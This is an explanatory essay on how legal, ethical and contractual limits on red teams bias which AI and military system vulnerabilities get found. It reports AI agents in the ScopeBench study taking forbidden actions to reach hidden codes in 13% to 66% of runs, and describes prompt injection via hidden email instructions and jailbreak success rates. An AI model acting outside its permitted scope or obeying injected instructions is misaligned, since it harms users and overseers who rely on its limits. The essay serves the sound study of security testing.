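# How legal and ethical limits on red teams bias which AI vulnerabilities are found

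## What do red teams do, and what are they forbidden to do?

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system with its owner's permission in order to find weaknesses before a hostile attacker does. Armies, banks and software companies have used red teams for decades. AI developers took up the practice in earnest after 2022, mostly to look for ways of making a model produce dangerous material, leak private information or follow an attacker's orders. The owner's permission comes with conditions. Testers may not bribe staff, break into a supplier's network or read customers' mail, although criminals and spies do all of these things. Most of the conditions are sensible, but they limit which weaknesses a red team can find and so affect what people later believe about the system's safety.

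*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), an article on testers' mental health, attributes the colour to the Soviet Union and does not mention Prussia. The US National Security Agency applied the method to computers in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems. After September 2001, red teams multiplied across the US government, and security testers began to break into buildings and deceive staff in addition to their technical work. Less than a year after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, DEF CON,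 a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

*Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Authorisation and emulation conflict, because a real adversary has no authorisation and so no conditions to follow. The more carefully a red team respects its authorisation, the less of the adversary's behaviour it can emulate.

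### Penetration tests, benchmarks and bug bounties

Red teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, explains that in a penetration test, a company hires skilled people to probe its network or applications as an attacker would, but in a controlled way and with permission. A red team exercise is mainly broader. European law requires many large banks and insurers to undergo red team attacks, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) distinguishes these from conventional penetration tests. A conventional test examines technical flaws, often in one system in isolation, while a red team carries out a whole attack on an organisation, including its people and procedures. Nobody warns the defenders, and the attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks. The terms are used loosely,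 though, and the same regulation calls its red team exercise "threat-led penetration testing".

A benchmark gives every model the same fixed inputs, whereas red teamers adapt each attempt to the model's last answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws this distinction in its glossary. Automation has blurred it. Some tools that developers offer for red teaming only run a stored list of prompts, according to a survey of such tools by the Georgetown research centre CSET, so they are effectively benchmarks. In the usual automated set-up, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), one model writes attacks, the target model answers, and a judge model decides whether each attack worked. The result is often reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful.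 Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare these rates even when the underlying tests measured different things.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who follow stated rules and report flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends bounties as a complement to penetration tests, because they bring continuous scrutiny from a wide pool of researchers. But these researchers choose where to look, so nobody plans the coverage, and they work under terms the company wrote without their input.

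### A model, a product, a company

When testing a bare model, red teams mostly type prompts, looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The most important limits on this work concern the model's outputs, because the proof that an attack worked may be an illegal image or a working recipe for a poison. In ordinary software testing, the proof is usually harmless, such as a screenshot of a file list.

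A product combines the model with other software and lets it act on things such as a mailbox, a payment account or a web browser. Testing a product can therefore affect other people's data and other firms' systems, which brings new prohibitions. The company that holds the model is a wider target still. An attacker can try to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by targeting engineers, offices, cloud accounts and contractors, without ever typing a prompt.

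Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should test whole systems because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI. Majumdar and colleagues similarly complain that AI red teaming has narrowed to flaws in the model. A model-only test can look almost unrestricted to anyone counting limits, because it never involves the staff and suppliers that a wider test would have to treat with care.

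### Rules of engagement, by way of an email assistant

Rules of engagement are the written terms that set which targets a red team may attack, how and when. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as constraints that the parties settle before a test and that authorize the team to carry out the listed activities without asking again. Their scope determines which systems and attack methods the test may cover.

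Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches shared files and drafts replies. CSET uses a similar assistant to illustrate a common danger, in which an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions and the assistant follows them and sends out company data. The company hires a red team for four weeks and sets up twenty mailboxes of invented correspondence. The testers may send anything they like to those mailboxes, but they may not open a real employee's mail, call the help desk with a false story, or access the servers of the small firm that makes the assistant's calendar plug-in.

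Microsoft's actual rules for testing its AI services are similar. Microsoft encourages testers to try to get round the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It forbids them to phish its employees, use anyone else's password (even one that has leaked publicly), look at customers' data, extract model weights or training data, or overload a service. A tester who finds a way in must stop at a proof of concept and report it, without exploring the internal network. The rules bind paying customers as well as outside researchers, so if the assistant ran on Microsoft's cloud, the company could not exempt a red team it hired.

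If the four weeks pass and no mail gets out, the company has learned something about hidden instructions in email, but nothing about an attacker who pays an administrator to change the assistant's settings, or one who takes over the plug-in maker and sends instructions from there.

Each of those routes, such as bribing an employee or compromising a supplier, defines a threat class, which is a group of attacks that share a route. A blind spot is a threat class that a test could not have revealed however long it ran, because the rules excluded it. If a four-week test ends before the team thinks of a clever email that it would have tried in the fifth week, that is a miss, not a blind spot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, and it gives limited access and resources as reasons why flaws go undetected.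 That is right, but even a team with unlimited resources could not discover that an administrator would take a bribe if the rules forbade it to offer one.

### Where the limits come from

Criminal law sets the firmest limits. An owner can authorize a break-in as a test, but only of systems the owner controls. The company in the example can let testers into its own mail server but not the plug-in maker's, and it cannot consent to blackmail on an employee's behalf. Some material, above all sexual imagery of children, is illegal to make or possess in most countries, and a good motive is generally no excuse.

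Privacy law protects people who have no part in the test. An employee's mailbox can hold messages from customers, job applicants and doctors who never agreed to let testers read them. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a manual for red team tests of financial firms, requires the test plan to state how the testers will safeguard the privacy of everyone involved. It also calls for legal review before anyone collects employees' passwords or searches criminal marketplaces for stolen data.

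Private parties set the limits in contracts and terms of service, and they can change them. Microsoft reserves the right to sue testers who break its rules or close their accounts, but it also offers a safe harbour, a promise of legal protection for people who test in good faith. The ECB advises firms to include a right to test in their contracts with technology suppliers, which can loosen these limits if the supplier agrees.

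Testers often deceive people, and research ethics can forbid a trick that frightens or humiliates someone even when the law allows it. Research ethics also covers harm to the testers themselves, who may spend their days reading violent or abusive output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that their employers owe them mental health support as a matter of workplace safety. A sensible employer will also limit this exposure, which leaves some of the worst material less thoroughly explored.

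The need to keep live systems safe also limits red teams. Bank tests run on the machines that move real money, and the ECB warns that testing could cause a crash, a service outage, or lost or altered data. The small group inside the bank that manages the test can halt it at any time.

One act often falls under several of these headings. Reading a stranger's mailbox can breach criminal law, privacy law and the provider's terms at once, so relaxing the terms would not make it permissible. Several bans in the ECB's list of forbidden activities are conditional. Testers may not carry out "unauthorised" destruction of equipment or bring in out-of-scope systems without authority, so the client could authorise either. The same list bans blackmail, threats and bribery unconditionally. The European Commission's parallel list omits those three, presumably because criminal codes already cover them.

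### Limits that a bigger budget would lift

Time, money and skill also limit a test, and people easily confuse them with the legal and ethical limits above. The ECB observes that real attackers may prepare for months, while testers work with limited time and resources and within moral, ethical and legal boundaries. Because of cost, such tests are normally run every three years, and the ECB suggests covering at most ten critical functions in each. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI testing happens in English, a skill gap that a company can fix by hiring people who speak other languages.

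With twice the budget, the testers could run the test longer, cover an eleventh function and try their attacks in Turkish, but they still would not be allowed to threaten anyone.

In practice, the records mix up the two kinds of limit. When testers are stuck, the client may give them a leg-up, such as a working password, to let them continue from the next step. The European Commission's definition of a leg-up covers any case in which testers cannot advance on their own, including for lack of time. The ECB requires a log of each one. But the entry "password supplied in week six" could mean that the testers ran out of time, that the defences held, or that the only remaining way forward was to bribe someone. A later reader cannot tell which of these very different findings it was unless the log includes the reason.

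### What each limit removes

The five limits in the table recur in both security testing and AI evaluation. The examples in the last column continue the email assistant case where possible.

| Limit | Main sources | Justification | Threat class it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribery or threats | Criminal law, research ethics | The fear or temptation is real for the employee, and so are the consequences of giving in | Bought or coerced insiders, such as an administrator paid to change the assistant's settings |
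| No harm to users | Research ethics, safety of live systems | Users did not agree to take part, and some injuries have no remedy | Attacks that work through injury to real people, such as prolonged manipulation of a vulnerable user |
| No third-party systems | Criminal law, contracts | The client cannot give consent for another organisation | Compromise of a supplier, such as the plug-in maker or the cloud host |
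| No real data | Privacy law, contracts | The people in the records never agreed, and every copy can leak | Attacks that depend on genuine records, such as finding a live password in an old email |
| No illegal output | Criminal law, research ethics | Making the material can itself be the offence, and it can harm others if it escapes | Use of a model to produce prohibited material, such as sexual images of children |

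Most of these limits should stand. A red team that threatened an employee to see whether he would give up his password would do him the same harm as a blackmailer, and the company would learn only how one person behaved on one occasion. Tests that harm users are just as hard to justify, because the harm is certain and the team may learn little. Without the limits there would also be fewer tests, and probably worse ones. A bank, for example, lets outsiders attack its payment systems only because it trusts them to stop where they said they would. Red teams can sometimes still learn about a forbidden attack by running a permitted test in its place.

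These limits are hardest to defend in the case of some terms of service. A ban on using other people's passwords protects those people, but a blanket ban on probing a model may protect little except its maker's reputation. Sinha and colleagues point out that the usage policies of leading AI providers often give good-faith researchers no protection. The ban on using real data is also somewhat flexible. Employees can agree to let testers read their mail, although the people they correspond with were never asked.

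## How does a rule about what to attack change what is found?

Suppose the company's email assistant obeys instructions hidden in an incoming message about once in every hundred tries. One test email will probably find nothing. The chance that a single email fails is 0.99, the chance that two fail is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance that a hundred fail is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. So a hundred emails have a 63% chance of exposing the flaw, and three hundred have a 95% chance. In general, if each attempt finds a flaw of threat class k with probability p_k, then n attempts find it at least once with probability

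1 − (1 − p_k)^n

For any p_k above zero, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. A ban on the whole class sets p_k to zero, so the probability is zero for every n and the class becomes a blind spot.

Some rules only lower p_k. If testers may email staff but may not pose as a colleague, their chance per email might fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. They would then need about 6,000 emails instead of 300 for the same 95% chance, which is much more work but still possible. A ban on one method also doesn't prevent testers from finding a flaw if a permitted method leads to it. Testers who may not offer bribes may still notice on the assistant's settings page that one administrator can change everything without a second person's approval.

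A test that is too short can produce the same blank result as a ban, but testers can fix that by paying for a longer one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a practice network called The Last Ones, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete. No model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, the chunks of text in which models read and write. AISI notes that a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first, which makes models look weaker at long tasks than they are. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, also found higher success rates at larger budgets. Even a thousand runs of The Last Ones capped at 5 million tokens would presumably all have failed, so p_k was zero under that cap, just as it is under a ban.

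The formula assumes that attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, but neither is true of real attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for prompt injection, the technical name for the hidden-instruction attack, against an older Anthropic model. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and a hundred attempts 63%. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates are probably lower because the 4.7% is an average over targets that give way quickly and targets that hardly ever do. A red team whose findings level off may therefore have used up the easy targets and learned little about the hard ones.

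The success rate of attacks can vary greatly between permitted targets. In 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. On a system that the model operates through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. A red team whose rules of engagement allowed only the coding environment would have reported that every attack on the model failed.

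*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents (models that act through software tools) thirty hacking tasks, each with a secret code that the agent can recover only by taking an action the scope forbids. In one task, the agent has an ordinary account at a company helpdesk and must check whether that account can reach a code in a restricted ticket. The agent cannot open the ticket directly, but a half-hidden internal function lets it reassign the ticket to itself and read it. The scope rule says to avoid changing who owns a ticket. The most capable of the eight models recovered the code in 81.1% of runs with no scope rule, and its rate fell by 71.7 percentage points when the rule applied. An agent that obeyed perfectly would have recovered no codes. Its report would have contained no successful attacks, and the client would have learned of the thirty real weaknesses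 only if the agent described the ones it noticed but did not exploit.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose that attackers succeed against the email assistant 100 times a year: 50 times through prompts, 30 times through suppliers such as the plug-in maker, and 20 times through insiders. The red team may try only prompts. It finds the flaws behind 90% of the prompt attacks, and the company fixes them. The report to the board shows a 90% reduction in successful attacks, but the fixes stop only 45 of the 100 attacks, so the true reduction is 45%.

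The 90% figure is correct for attacks through prompts, but it becomes wrong when someone summarising the test leaves out "through prompts".

The 45% figure is optimistic, because it holds only if attackers give up when they find one route closed. If the attackers behind a third of the 45 blocked attacks tried again through suppliers or insiders and succeeded, the number stopped would fall to 30.

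| Route | Successful attacks before the test | After repairs | After a third of blocked attacks switch route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 30 | 30 | 39 |
| Insiders | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 70 |
| True reduction | | 45% | 30% |

If all 45 switched and succeeded, the reduction would be zero, but the report would still show 90%. In general, the true reduction equals s × r × (1 − d), where s is the share of attacks that use routes within scope, r is the share of those attacks that the repairs stop (the only quantity the test measures), and d is the share of stopped attacks that succeed by another route.

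Counting attacks also treats them all as equally harmful. If each insider attack did five times the damage of any other, the repairs would have removed only 25% of the damage, even with no switching. But if one repair made the assistant ask a person before sending anything outside the company, it might also stop half of the supplier attacks, and the true reduction would be 60% before any switching. This is a good reason to prefer repairs that limit what an attacker can do after getting in, whatever the route.

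In practice the company would not know the split of 50, 30 and 20. The red team tested only one of the three routes, so any estimate has to come from another source, such as records of past incidents.

### Effort, substitutes and silence

Testers who may not attack suppliers spend that time on prompts instead, where each extra attempt is less likely to find something new. If each attempt has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the first 50 attempts have a 92% chance of finding it, and the next 50 raise that chance by only 7 percentage points. Those next 50 attempts would have had a 92% chance of finding a flaw on an equally weak route that nobody had tried. The rules also affect who is on the team. Sinha and colleagues observe that rules of engagement favour certain kinds of expertise and tools as well as certain risks. A company that forbids deceiving its staff has no reason to hire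 a tester who is good at it, so the team lacks someone who could point out what it is missing.

If the permitted test that replaces a forbidden attack is too weak, it may leave the company worse informed than an admitted gap would. Suppose the company thinks it 50% likely that its staff have a weakness that would lead someone to hand over a password, and that if they do, each realistic attempt would succeed one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, after n failures the probability that the weakness exists is

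q(1 − p)^n / [q(1 − p)^n + 1 − q]

where q is the starting probability and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the weakness is there. Fifty realistic attempts that all fail bring the probability down from 50% to about 0.5%. Now suppose the ethics rules permit only a tame email that would work one time in a hundred. Fifty failures of that kind bring it down to 38%. If the rules ban every attempt, p is zero and the probability stays at 50%. The trouble starts when the report says "fifty attempts to deceive staff, no successes" and a manager takes the tame emails for realistic ones. The manager then believes 0.5% where 38% would be right. With an outright ban, at least the absence of results is plain to see.

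Companies repair the flaws that red teams find, because a security department can hardly ask for money to fix a flaw that nobody has demonstrated. In the invented example, half of the successful attacks came through suppliers and insiders before the test. After the repairs, and before any attackers switch routes, those two routes account for 50 of the remaining 55 successful attacks, or 91%. If the company then plans next year's test around this year's findings, it will send the team to test prompts again. US weapons testers have worked under restrictive rules for decades, so this problem did not begin with AI developers.

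People also take a lack of reported problems as a sign that a system is safe. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) warned early on that a system may wrongly appear not to discriminate if nobody asked the red team to look for discrimination. The software developer Willison (2026) made a related point about an assistant that had withstood some 6,000 malicious emails. He thought that training against such attacks was working, but still advised against using a model wherever a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The failed emails are decent evidence of safety only against the kinds of attack people tried.

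Differences in what companies test also make their results harder to compare. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, Anthropic published prompt injection results for four kinds of use (tools, coding, operating a computer and browsing), while OpenAI published a single score, based on known attacks, for connectors to other services. Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. The companies, rather than the law, set these limits. A customer who compares the published figures is comparing what each company chose to test as much as how well each model resisted attack.

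### When a test makes things look worse

Tests can also overstate risk. A red team often starts with design documents, a working password or a friendly engineer who answers questions, so it may find in a day a flaw that an outsider would take months to find, or never find. This access is useful for fixing flaws, but it makes the team's success rate too high an estimate of the chance of a real break-in. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 comes from a test without the safeguards that Anthropic can add. With them, the figure was 57.1%, which is still a bad result.

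Contrived scenarios have a similar effect. Caldwell and colleagues estimate that their eight models broke the scope rule in 13% to 66% of runs. An agent could reach its goal in these tasks only by breaking the rule, so they treat the rates as an upper bound on what agents would do if a permitted route also existed. The violation count is probably also too high. Of the 558 violations, 227 are certain because the agent submitted a code it could have got only through a forbidden action. A judge model flagged the other 331, and when a human expert checked 50 runs that the judge had flagged, the expert found no violation in 14 of them. The tasks also resemble a hacking contest, so agents may have realized they were being tested, which could make them more careful or more reckless than usual.

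Inside knowledge does not always help the attacker. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to AI red teaming in China. One said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines, fall into the "defense trap" and become less creative.

Exaggeration and omission usually affect different threat classes, so they rarely cancel out. An inflated figure for prompt attacks does not make up for having no figure for insider attacks. It probably makes matters worse by giving the company another reason to spend its money on prompts.

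### How much do the instructions matter?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a test's results can depend on the instructions given to red teamers, who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, set out to measure the effect of the instructions. They first reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names a risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The rest are the testers' expertise, the target and how testers reach it, permitted and forbidden actions, the tester's role, the scoring, the format of results, limits on time or queries, whether testers work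 simultaneously, and their pay.

Legal and ethical limits belong under permitted and forbidden actions. People often get a list of things not to do, whereas automated attackers are often told to disregard law and ethics, because otherwise their own safety training may make them refuse. One set of instructions from Gray Swan for human security professionals forbids destructive actions but asks testers to document whether such actions would have been feasible. This takes little effort and keeps a flaw in the report when nobody may exploit it, so it would have suited the helpdesk task well.

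Feffer and colleagues classify 20 of the manual exercises by whether they restricted the testers' methods, and count 16 as unrestricted. They seem to apply the "unrestricted" label too broadly, because it includes an AISI competition whose instructions they describe elsewhere as imposing specific rules of engagement.

The experiment used the instructions from five real exercises run for human testers by Anthropic, Meta, AISI, Gray Swan and the Korean university KAIST. A language model rewrote each one to target one of three risk domains (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific also named instructions for making the poison ricin. Five exercises, three domains and three levels gave 45 instruction sets. For each of five target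 models, all with openly available weights, an attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them using a standard automatic method. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

The attack success rates varied by domain and by level of detail:

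| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Narrower | Most specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions made attacks less successful for autonomy and physical harm. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded least often at the middle level of detail and most often at the highest. The success rate dropped most sharply on GLM-5.2, the largest target, where physical harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time under the broad instructions and about 5% under the two more detailed versions. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a grave harm triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer requests avoided them. If so, a red team told to look for ricin recipes could get a reassuring result on a model that would have failed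 a broader search for ways to hurt people.

Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. The rate was lower for instructions that defined the harm (15.1%) than for those that did not (18.7%). Short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions both had higher success rates than medium-length ones (14.9%).

Feffer and colleagues deliberately assigned the domain and the level of detail, so those comparisons are experimental. They only observed the effects of length, examples and definitions, which varied with the five templates. Two templates had examples and three did not, and the split for definitions was also two against three. With so few templates, something else about them could easily explain the differences. When a stronger attacking model repeated the work, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant in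 the original analysis, but they became significant again once the researchers removed the term that allowed for other differences between templates. The results for domain and level of detail deserve more weight because they held up in both versions.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that what an exercise looks for matters nearly as much as which model it tests. In their statistical analysis, a typical change of risk domain multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, the change of domain would raise the rate to about 20%, and the change of model would raise it to about 21%.

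That conclusion depends heavily on which models the researchers could test. They emailed several companies for permission to attack closed models, got no reply, and did not test those models. The licences of some open models also ruled them out. The researchers had authorised access to one unnamed frontier model, and when they added it as a sixth target, the typical effect of changing the model rose from a factor of 1.31 to about 5.7, far above the factor of 1.24 for changing the domain. The near-tie between domain and model therefore holds among five fairly similar open models, and the need for permission is a large part of why the main comparison included only those five.

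The results call for caution for other reasons too. The attackers were programs, and people might respond to instructions differently. The study used a single judge model to determine what counted as harm, and another judge might have produced different rates. Some target models were compressed, which may have weakened their safeguards. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack worked.

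The experiment's main limitation as evidence about legal and ethical limits is that it varied the wording of instructions and did not test bans, such as a ban on attacking suppliers or staff. It still supports the more modest claim that a low count of harms partly reflects the testers' instructions, even when they may try anything they can type. If the rules exclude a threat class completely, testers will find no flaws in it because they make no attempts. How a ban changes human testers' work on the targets they may still attack remains unmeasured.

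### Why AI red teams mostly test models

Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams for neglecting the systems and people around the model. They distinguish micro-level red teaming, which tests the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole system from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. A red team testing the email assistant at the micro level sends it hostile messages. At the macro level, the team might ask whether the assistant needs access to every shared file, who can change its settings, and what would happen if the plug-in maker went out of business. Majumdar and colleagues also say that most AI experts don't consider insider risks at all.

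Legal and ethical limits explain part of the focus on models, since a team needs few people's permission to test one. They cannot explain all of it, because much macro-level work consists of reading plans and asking difficult questions in meetings, which no law forbids. Habit and convenience must also play a part. A prompt attack produces a number that is easy to tabulate, and a machine can repeat the attack ten thousand times overnight.

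Paying almost no attention to insiders is hard to justify, but there is a reasonable case for testing models first. Thousands of products may rely on one model, so fixing it can protect all of them, while its developer has no right to test each customer's office. Majumdar and colleagues also do not measure how much harm comes from model flaws and how much from everything else, so their work cannot show how far the balance of attention is off.

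Interviews by Ren and colleagues show how an employer can narrow a test without any legal restriction. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, when a serious finding would mean expensive rework. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. In such a test, p_k is at or near zero for a harm that involves none of those terms. Another tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win.

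In one case, a team testing weather prediction software got into the system behind it and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Managers initially liked the team's fabricated disaster reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. When they understood the implications, they ordered the team to stop. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

Seventeen interviews in one country cannot show how common this is. Some participants were recruited through other participants' contacts, more than half had under a year's experience, and the managers' side is missing. But the accounts matter for anyone reading a list of what a red team did not test, because "out of scope" may mean that the law forbade an attack or that a manager did not want to hear the result. If a manager set the limit, the company can lift it whenever it likes.

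## What have decades of security testing missed because of their rules?

Some published accounts of US military red teams are unusually frank about what the teams could not do. The fullest is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff read reports on selected weapons that the Department of Defense had tested during development between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed testers, the National Security Agency (NSA) and officials from nine weapons programmes. Nearly every major programme tested in those years had flaws that an enemy could have used to stop the weapon from doing its job.

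Many of the flaws were basic. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up online. One team displayed a message on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

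Defenders often noticed nothing. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and operators missed another team that was deliberately conspicuous. On one system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had stopped looking at it. When testers forced another system to reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed anyway.

GAO still concluded that the flaws the Pentagon knew about were probably a small part of the total. It inferred this from the limits on the tests and did not estimate how many flaws the tests missed. Only some of those limits came from rules.

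### What the testers left alone

GAO identified two kinds of networks that testers had been forbidden to attack or use. Officials from one test agency said that, in at least one case, a weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the red team could not attack because parts of the network and its data were proprietary. In another test, security concerns kept the team from using classified networks to reach the weapon. Each example comes from a single test or agency, so GAO's review cannot show how common such bans were.

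The other gaps seem to have different causes. The tests generally did not target industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as a ship's engines or fire suppression, but GAO mentions no rule against testing them. Defense officials said that programme offices might not know which control systems their own weapons contained, which suggests that the gap came more from ignorance than from legal or ethical limits.

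Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of every test that GAO reviewed, so the tests would have missed them. GAO does not explain the exclusion, but the reason may have been practical. A team that attacks through a network doesn't have the tools or training to take a circuit board apart and check where its chips came from.

Time also limited the tests. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and unspecified "external factors" cut one short, leaving the team only 41 hours with the system. Defense officials contrasted this with a determined adversary, who could spend months or years on the same target. A team with less time makes fewer attempts and can do less of the patient reconnaissance that gives some attacks a chance of working. More hours would have eased both problems, but they would not have got anyone into the contractor's network.

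Short tests also push teams toward the easiest way in, and GAO notes that testers do not go on to find every flaw an adversary could use. This makes it harder to attribute missed flaws to the rules. A team that gets in with a factory password on the first morning has little reason to attack the contractor as well, even if the rules allowed it.

Some weapons had no cybersecurity test. A few were too early in development, others had entered service before the Pentagon took such tests seriously, and in some cases officials feared that a test would interfere with operations. Test officials said that, before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid the tests, arguing that nobody had given them cybersecurity requirements to meet. Of these reasons, only the fear of disrupting operations resembles the safety limits in a red team's rules of engagement.

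### The dispute over inside information

Some programme officials did not accept the results. Officials from one programme told GAO that the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another complained that testers had asked for design details, and argued that a test is unrealistic if the programme office has to point out the system's weak spots.

Test organisations and the NSA dismissed this, saying that real adversaries do not work under testers' constraints, such as short schedules and limited funding. Testers receive information and access so that they can imitate moderate to advanced attackers more closely.

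The officials' objection is fair if the question is how likely a break-in is, since inside help inflates a red team's success rate. But it doesn't excuse a factory password, and several officials had weak grounds for their confidence in their systems. Some of their programmes had never had a cyber test. The only evidence officials at one defense agency could offer was a list of the security controls they had installed, and testers routinely defeated such controls because they were badly configured.

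The testers' reply is stronger, but it addresses only limits on time and money. Inside information does make up for those, since a network diagram can save months of reconnaissance. It cannot make up for a ban on testing certain networks, which neither side raised. A team may know exactly how a contractor's corporate network connects to a weapon and still be unable to find out whether that network would keep an attacker out. The team could report the connection as a worry, but officials who doubted attacks that had succeeded would probably give even less weight to one that nobody had tried.

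### The Pentagon's tests since 2018

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees weapons testing and reports on it each year. At Congress's direction, the office has also run a programme since fiscal 2003 that sends red teams against military commands during major exercises. It supported 45 assessments in fiscal 2021, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*.

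Some of the gaps GAO described have narrowed. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers the year to September 2023, describes an operation in which three red teams worked inside military networks for about six months. The usual exercise or test lasts one or two weeks. The longer stay gave the teams time to do stealthier reconnaissance and find subtler weaknesses. By then there were also special assessments of industrial control systems, and testers had begun to send attacks through radio signals. Relatively simple radio attacks disrupted critical missions. In 2018 GAO had warned that officials felt reassured because their weapons weren't connected to the internet, and that they overlooked radio and radar receivers as ways in.

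These improvements suggest that many of the earlier misses came from a lack of money, tools and attention. DOT&E does not mention any rule that had to change before testers could attack a control system or transmit a radio signal. Its account of the year does not mention counterfeit parts, so it gives no sign that this gap had closed.

Prohibitions remained, especially on testing commercial clouds, the rented data centres to which the Pentagon has been moving classified data and important missions. According to the trade news site MeriTalk, DOT&E called in its fiscal 2020 report for realistic attacks on a commercial cloud service and its underlying infrastructure, and noted that these would require agreements. Three years later, DOT&E reported that limited access to the providers' proprietary infrastructure had prevented any independent assessment of how well commercial clouds would survive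 an attack, even though the Pentagon's main cloud contracts and recent legislation already required such tests. This restriction is much like the one on the contractor's network, but it affects infrastructure on which many missions depend.

The fiscal 2023 account describes three other restrictions. Intelligence about the most advanced adversaries is often so secret that testers cannot fully imitate those adversaries. Exercises generally do not permit severe disruption, so DOT&E designed a war game to let commanders experience it on paper. Finally, the people who run the networks that control nuclear weapons lack the capacity to operate and test those networks at the same time, and DOT&E is paying for a virtual copy of some of the older systems. This last limit has the same effect as a ban during any one test, but spare equipment would remove it.

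According to the same account, red teams had lost many of their experienced and expert members over several years, partly because private companies paid better. A team without that expertise can't test attacks that require it, even when the rules permit them. A year earlier, DOT&E had blamed persistent shortages of resources and staff for the Pentagon's limited ability to test against red teams that portray hostile states.

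There has been some progress in testing commercial clouds. DOT&E lists an assessment of Oracle's cloud from June 2024, but its director still named testing in commercial clouds as a challenge in the *2024 Annual Report*. In an instruction on cloud services, DoD (2025) tells component heads to ensure that every cloud contract includes independent, realistic tests by an accredited red team. That should help, but the 2023 experience shows that a contract can require a test for some time before testers get access.

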